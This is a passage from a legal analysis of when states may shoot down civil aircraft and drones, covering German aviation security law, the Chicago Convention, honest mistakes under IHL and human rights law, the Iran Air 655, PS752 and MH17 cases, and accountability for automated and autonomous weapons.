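The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), a federal government bill, built on that change. It added Section 15a to the Act, which lets the armed forces use weapons or other means, such as jammers, against unmanned aircraft to prevent an especially grave accident. The Bundestag, the lower house, adopted the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026, according to its *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026). The Bundesrat, the upper house, chose on 6 March not to send it to mediation, according to its resolution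 of the same name (2026). The Bundeswehr's *Rechtslage Inland* (2026), a web page from June, describes gaps in the Act as closed.

The government's explanatory notes add conditions that the section does not state. The circumstances must indicate that someone will use the drone against human life or a critical installation, and force must be the only way to stop it. Their examples include attacks on a crowd at a large event and on a gas terminal. The bill also speeds up the decision. The defence minister no longer has to consult the interior minister when a disaster threatens a single region, and the ministry can delegate the decision, for example to the head of the air force.

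Section 15a applies only if the aircraft is unmanned, and an operator may not be certain of that either. A large drone and a light aircraft can look much alike on radar. The notes also exempt armed force against drones from the Act's requirement to observe, warn and divert first. That makes sense for a drone, which may have no one to answer a warning. But if the contact is a light aircraft, its pilot may lose the chance to turn away that the judges relied on in 2006. Proportionality still applies and may require a warning if there is time. It also covers danger to people on the ground, since a drone full of explosives can kill people if it falls on a crowd.

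The armed forces have other powers against drones. The government treats a foreign state's military drone in German airspace as a matter of national defence, which does not require a disaster. The Bundestag's research service noted in October 2025 that the armed forces could already shoot at drones of any origin over their own sites. After an attack with an explosive drone on Leipzig airport, some politicians and lawyers wanted wider powers. In response, Groh (2026), in *Im Zweifel ist alles Verteidigung* ("When in doubt, everything is defence"), argues that Germany needs neither a broader concept of defence nor a constitutional amendment, provided that the police and the armed forces practise together for such crises.

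### Peacetime and armed conflict

In peacetime, international law also protects civil aircraft. After the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, the members of ICAO agreed in 1984 to add Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The article took effect in 1998. It says that states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and that when they intercept one they must not endanger the people aboard. If an aircraft enters a state's airspace without permission, the state may order it to land. The aircraft must obey, but the article does not allow the state to shoot at an aircraft that refuses.

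The article preserves states' rights under the United Nations Charter, including self-defence against an armed attack. A government that shot down a hijacked airliner to prevent an attack like those of 11 September 2001 could rely on that clause, though others might dispute whether a hijacking by criminals is an armed attack. European governments would also have to comply with the European Convention on Human Rights, which permits lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary" for purposes such as defending people from unlawful violence.

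None of these peacetime rules lets a state weigh airline passengers' lives against a military advantage. During an armed conflict, IHL governs attacks, and Article 89 of the Chicago Convention preserves the freedom of action of states affected by war. If enemy fighters seized an airliner with 200 passengers and steered it at an air base, that use might make the airliner a military objective. The commander would then have to weigh the passengers' deaths as incidental harm against the military advantage of shooting it down. They would also have to meet the Harvard manual's other conditions, such as having no feasible way to make the aircraft land.

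High stakes can justify the shot in that case because the commander knows what the aircraft is and how the enemy is using it. It is unclear whether the German constitution would still forbid the shot, because the judges limited their ruling to operations "outside of a state of war".

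## Who answers for an honest mistake

Suppose the warship's operator makes the radio call, checks the codes, reasonably concludes that the contact is a bomber, and destroys an airliner. Lawyers who agree on those facts still disagree about whether the shot was lawful. Some say it was, because the operator did what the law requires on the information available. Others say it was unlawful because an airliner is a civilian object, but would excuse the operator.

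Whether a mistaken strike is unlawful matters to the victims' families, because a state generally owes reparation for harm only if it broke international law. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker whom the military had mistaken for a terrorist. Verdict's *A Tragic Mistake* (2021) explains that the law did not require the United States to compensate Ahmadi's family, so it was left to the military to discuss whether to pay.

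### The Hostages trial

The usual starting point is the *Hostages* trial, in which an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried German generals for crimes in occupied Europe. One of them, Lothar Rendulic, commanded an army that retreated from Finland into northern Norway in late 1944. Expecting Soviet troops to follow, the army evacuated the province of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, bridges and ports. The Soviet pursuit never reached the scale Rendulic had feared.

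According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949), the judges accepted that the destruction Rendulic was charged with might well have been unnecessary in retrospect. They still acquitted him of it, because they had to judge "the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". He knew that the Soviets had ships and open land routes, and the cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible.

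The rule does not protect every sincere belief. The judges expected a commander to consider "all the factors and existing possibilities", and they did not let another general, Wilhelm List, plead ignorance of reports sent to his headquarters. A commander who received an incomplete report had to ask for a better one. By the same reasoning, a captain who ignored a report that the ship's identification equipment had failed could not claim that an aircraft's silence had looked hostile.

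Rendulic's case also differs from the warship's because he had weeks to decide and the charge concerned property. The judges added that they did not have to determine whether the military necessity really existed, only whether he had judged it honestly. The case is therefore good authority for acquitting the operator, but it doesn't establish that the shot was lawful.

### The operator's criminal liability

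The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge, and defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. An operator who believes that an airliner is a bomber does not intend to attack a civilian object, so the mistake defeats the charge.

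Opinio Juris' *MH17 Should Be Framed as Murder, Not as a War Crime* (2014) argues that someone who honestly believes a target is military does not commit a war crime by attacking it, even if the belief is grossly negligent. It finds the same rule in the case law of the Yugoslavia tribunal, which accepted recklessness but not negligence as a basis for conviction. An operator who carelessly skips the radio call may therefore breach the duty to verify without committing a war crime.

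A mistake about the law is different because Article 32 rarely excuses it. An operator makes such a mistake if they correctly identify the contact as an airliner but think that it became a lawful target by entering a no-fly zone.

An operator who fires on an aircraft believing it is a bomber, and hits an airliner, has acted on a false belief, but one who believed only that it was 70% likely to be a bomber may not have. The second operator knew that three such shots in ten would hit something else, and took that risk. The International Criminal Court would probably still acquit, because knowing of a 30% chance of error is not the same as being aware that the aircraft is civilian. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's approach, consciously accepting that risk might count as reckless, and much would depend on how good the operator's reasons for firing were.

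*“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) argues that some of the events armed forces call mistakes are criminally culpable, although the people responsible often face no consequences. A draft of the article, *Mistakes in War* (2024), describes the American bombing of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The US military disciplined sixteen service members but called the attack a "tragic accident" and found no war crime.

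### The state's responsibility

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The standard text is a set of articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under the articles, fault is not a general requirement, and what counts as a breach depends on each rule. They list six circumstances that can preclude wrongfulness, including self-defence and necessity but not mistake. The book *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law* examines how a mistake could affect whether the act counts as the state's, whether it breached the rule, and whether anything excuses the breach.

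The second of these is the difficult one in the warship's case. On one reading, the ban on making civilian objects "the object of attack" forbids attacking what one knows, or ought to know, is civilian, so a state that makes a reasonable mistake has broken no rule. The other reading takes the ban literally, because it lacks the word "feasible", which limits the duty to verify. On that reading, the state breaches the ban once its missile hits the airliner it was aimed at, even if the mistake was reasonable.

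RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) takes the first reading of IHL, but also finds state practice inconsistent and a customary defence of mistake at best "emerging". In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2023) thinks that it is hard to hold states responsible for attacks by autonomous weapons because IHL's treatment of mistakes is unclear, not because of the use of AI.

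After Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 in January 2020, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic analysed the legal effect of such mistakes on the blog EJIL: Talk! He considers the rules on when states may use force, IHL and human rights law separately, because one missile strike can fall under all three and a mistake need not have the same effect in each. Opinio Juris' *Aerial Incident of 25 December 2024* (2026) reads Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention as ruling out force against civil aircraft for any purpose. If so, a mistake may not defeat a claim under the Convention, even where it would defeat one under IHL.

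### The question the European Court left open

Milanovic and Shah put the issue of mistake to the European Court of Human Rights in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*. Part of the case concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile fired from separatist-held eastern Ukraine destroyed the airliner, killing all 298 people aboard. The judges accepted that the missile crew had most likely mistaken it for a military aircraft.

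In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the judges asked whether a mistake about the target always violates the principle of distinction, or whether an honest and reasonable mistake removes the intent needed for a breach. They did not answer, because they would have had to decide only if the mistake had been shown to be honest and reasonable. That depended partly on whether those in charge had done everything feasible to verify the target.

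Russia had supplied the launcher without the other units of its missile system. The launcher's own radar could recognise friendly military aircraft but labelled everything else, including airliners, a "foe". Russia gave the judges no information about any other checks, so they inferred that there had been none. They found that Russia had breached the duties to distinguish civilian from military targets and to take precautions in attack. They also held that Russia should have acted beforehand to protect airliners, for example by warning airlines about the launcher.

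The ruling would not condemn the warship's operator, who made every feasible check. But it would count heavily against a navy that relied on a display unable to distinguish a bomber from an airliner, even if its crew sincerely believed the label.

### Honest belief in human rights law

The European Court's test for mistakes comes from *McCann v United Kingdom*. In March 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army, believing they were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three were unarmed and carried no detonator. In 1995 the Court held that force may be justified if it rests on an honest belief "perceived, for good reasons, to be valid at the time", even if the belief proves false.

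The phrase "for good reasons" makes this sound like the reasonable attacker test. The RMLNLU article nevertheless calls it subjective, and a later judgment supports that description. In 2016 the Court considered the case of Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police had shot after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. The Court treated the reasonableness of the officers' belief mainly as evidence of whether they honestly held it, and assessed it from their point of view. An operator who makes an honest but unreasonable mistake might therefore be treated more leniently under human rights law than under IHL, although human rights law is usually stricter.

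A state can be responsible for a killing even when the soldiers who fired made an honest mistake. In *McCann* the judges cleared the soldiers but found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. They had then presented their suspicions to the soldiers as facts, which made lethal force almost unavoidable. A "hostile" label that doesn't show how uncertain the identification is could mislead an operator in the same way.

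### What followed the two airliner cases

No one stood trial for the destruction of Iran Air flight 655. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 1989, and the two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage-earner and $150,000 for each of the others, without admitting legal liability. The settlement is weak evidence of whether the shootdown was lawful, since a state may pay because it thinks it broke the law or because it wants to avoid an adverse ruling.

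In April 2023, an Iranian court sentenced ten members of the country's military over flight 752, in a trial that the victims' states called a sham, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Iran files UN court case against Ukraine, Canada, Sweden and UK*.

Two international cases are also under way, both brought by Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain. The first began with their joint application to the International Court of Justice, *Aerial Incident of 8 January 2020* (2023), which relies on the Montreal Convention of 1971. The convention requires states to prevent and punish attacks on civil aircraft. It covers "unlawfully and intentionally" destroying an aircraft, so the crew's mistake may matter here too. According to the Court's order (2025), the four states filed their main pleading in October 2024 and Iran objected to the Court's jurisdiction in January 2025. The four states answered those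 objections in May 2025.

The second case began in January 2024 before the ICAO Council and alleges a breach of Article 3 bis. In March 2025 the Council decided that it had jurisdiction. It did not decide whether Iran was responsible, although some news reports said it had. Iran appealed to the ICJ a month later, and the appeal paused the ICAO case. The four states filed their reply on 27 March 2026 (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026), and PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline* lists that filing as the latest step in the litigation. Nearly seven years after the shootdown, no international court has ruled on whether Iran broke the law.

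In its appeal, Iran repeated that the crew had fired "without obtaining authorisation", according to CTV News' *Iran takes Canada, UK, Sweden, Ukraine to court over 2020 downed jet*. That claim may explain the convictions in Iran, but it does little to help Iran abroad, because under the International Law Commission's articles a state answers for its armed forces even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. The missile crew also did not make the decision to leave the airspace open to airliners that night.

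The proceedings over MH17 have gone further. The ICAO Council found in May 2025 that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under the Chicago Convention, and by July was considering reparations, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Q&A* (2025). In November 2022 a Dutch court had convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian of murder in their absence, sentenced them to life imprisonment, and acquitted a third Russian (Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing flight MH17* reports both decisions). The three had no right to fight as lawful combatants, so shooting down a military aircraft would also have been murder, and the mistake was no defence. The same mistake can be a defence for the warship's operator, who does have that right.

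### Blame for a decision that others made

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the people who built and bought the system, at the expense of the operator's reputation and perhaps liberty.

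Suppose the navy knew that the label "hostile, 70%" was often wrong near air routes, but set the display to give the operator four seconds to respond. Criminal law would probably not punish the operator for a mistake, but an inquiry could still end the operator's career by finding that a human approved the shot. The table compares this case with four others in which the ship destroys an airliner.

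| What happened | Operator's war crime under the Rome Statute | State's breach of IHL |
|---|---|---|
| The operator made every feasible check and reasonably believed it was a bomber | No | Disputed |
| The operator honestly believed it was a bomber but skipped a radio call | No | Yes |
| The operator thought it was probably an airliner and fired anyway | Doubtful | Yes |
| The operator knew it was an airliner on an ordinary flight | Yes | Yes |
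| The navy gave the operator a label it knew was unreliable and four seconds | Probably not | Yes |

In the last row, the people most at fault are ashore and are hard to convict. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to act. But it applies only if the forces committed a crime, and an operator who makes an honest mistake hasn't committed one. A commander can be guilty directly, for example by ordering crews to fire on contacts known to be airliners, but buying a bad display shows carelessness, not intent. Designers are even harder to convict, because they may have finished their work years before the war without intending anyone's death.

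*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) lists some of the ways scholars have suggested to fill the gap. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias propose a form of liability for commanders who use autonomous cyber weapons. Rebecca Crootof proposes "war torts", a system of civil responsibility for the harm such weapons do. Crootof's proposal fits the warship case better, because the families would not have to find a guilty individual before the state had to pay.

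Some officers would accept the blame regardless. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the target was the enemy, so Ramos approved the shot, which wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told the commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility", and uses the episode to argue for keeping people in lethal decisions in ground combat. That attitude is admirable in an officer who knew the soldiers and could have asked them another question. The operator had only four seconds and a label, with no chance to ask anyone, and a navy shouldn't rely on an operator's willingness to take the blame as a substitute for its own responsibility.

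### When no operator is connected

In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis showed that it flew without any link to a person and steered itself with a commercial Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering.

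Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that "the drone operators selected a target category, not a victim," and concludes that it is hard to hold anyone legally responsible for the deaths. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. If the enemy jams the drone's link, the only evidence of what people decided is the instructions they gave before launch, and nobody may be able to establish afterwards what the drone detected. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty that imposes enforceable obligations on states and makes the companies that build such weapons liable. The text that government experts adopted in September assigns these companies no responsibility.

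The argument about evidence is strong, but the Zaporizhzhia case is a less clear example of an accountability gap than it first appears. People chose the petrol station. Unless its tanks were supporting Ukrainian military operations, they were civilian objects, and whoever ordered the attack could be found guilty of a war crime without any inquiry into the software. If the tanks were a lawful target, the questions are whether the planners took feasible precautions and whether they expected excessive harm to people nearby. Both questions concern decisions people made before launch, and a state can be responsible for those decisions even if no one intended the deaths.

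Russia may well still avoid answering, because the families have few places to bring a claim. The European Court of Human Rights, which ruled on MH17, can hear cases against Russia only about events before 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention. Russia has also said it will not pay what the Court awards.
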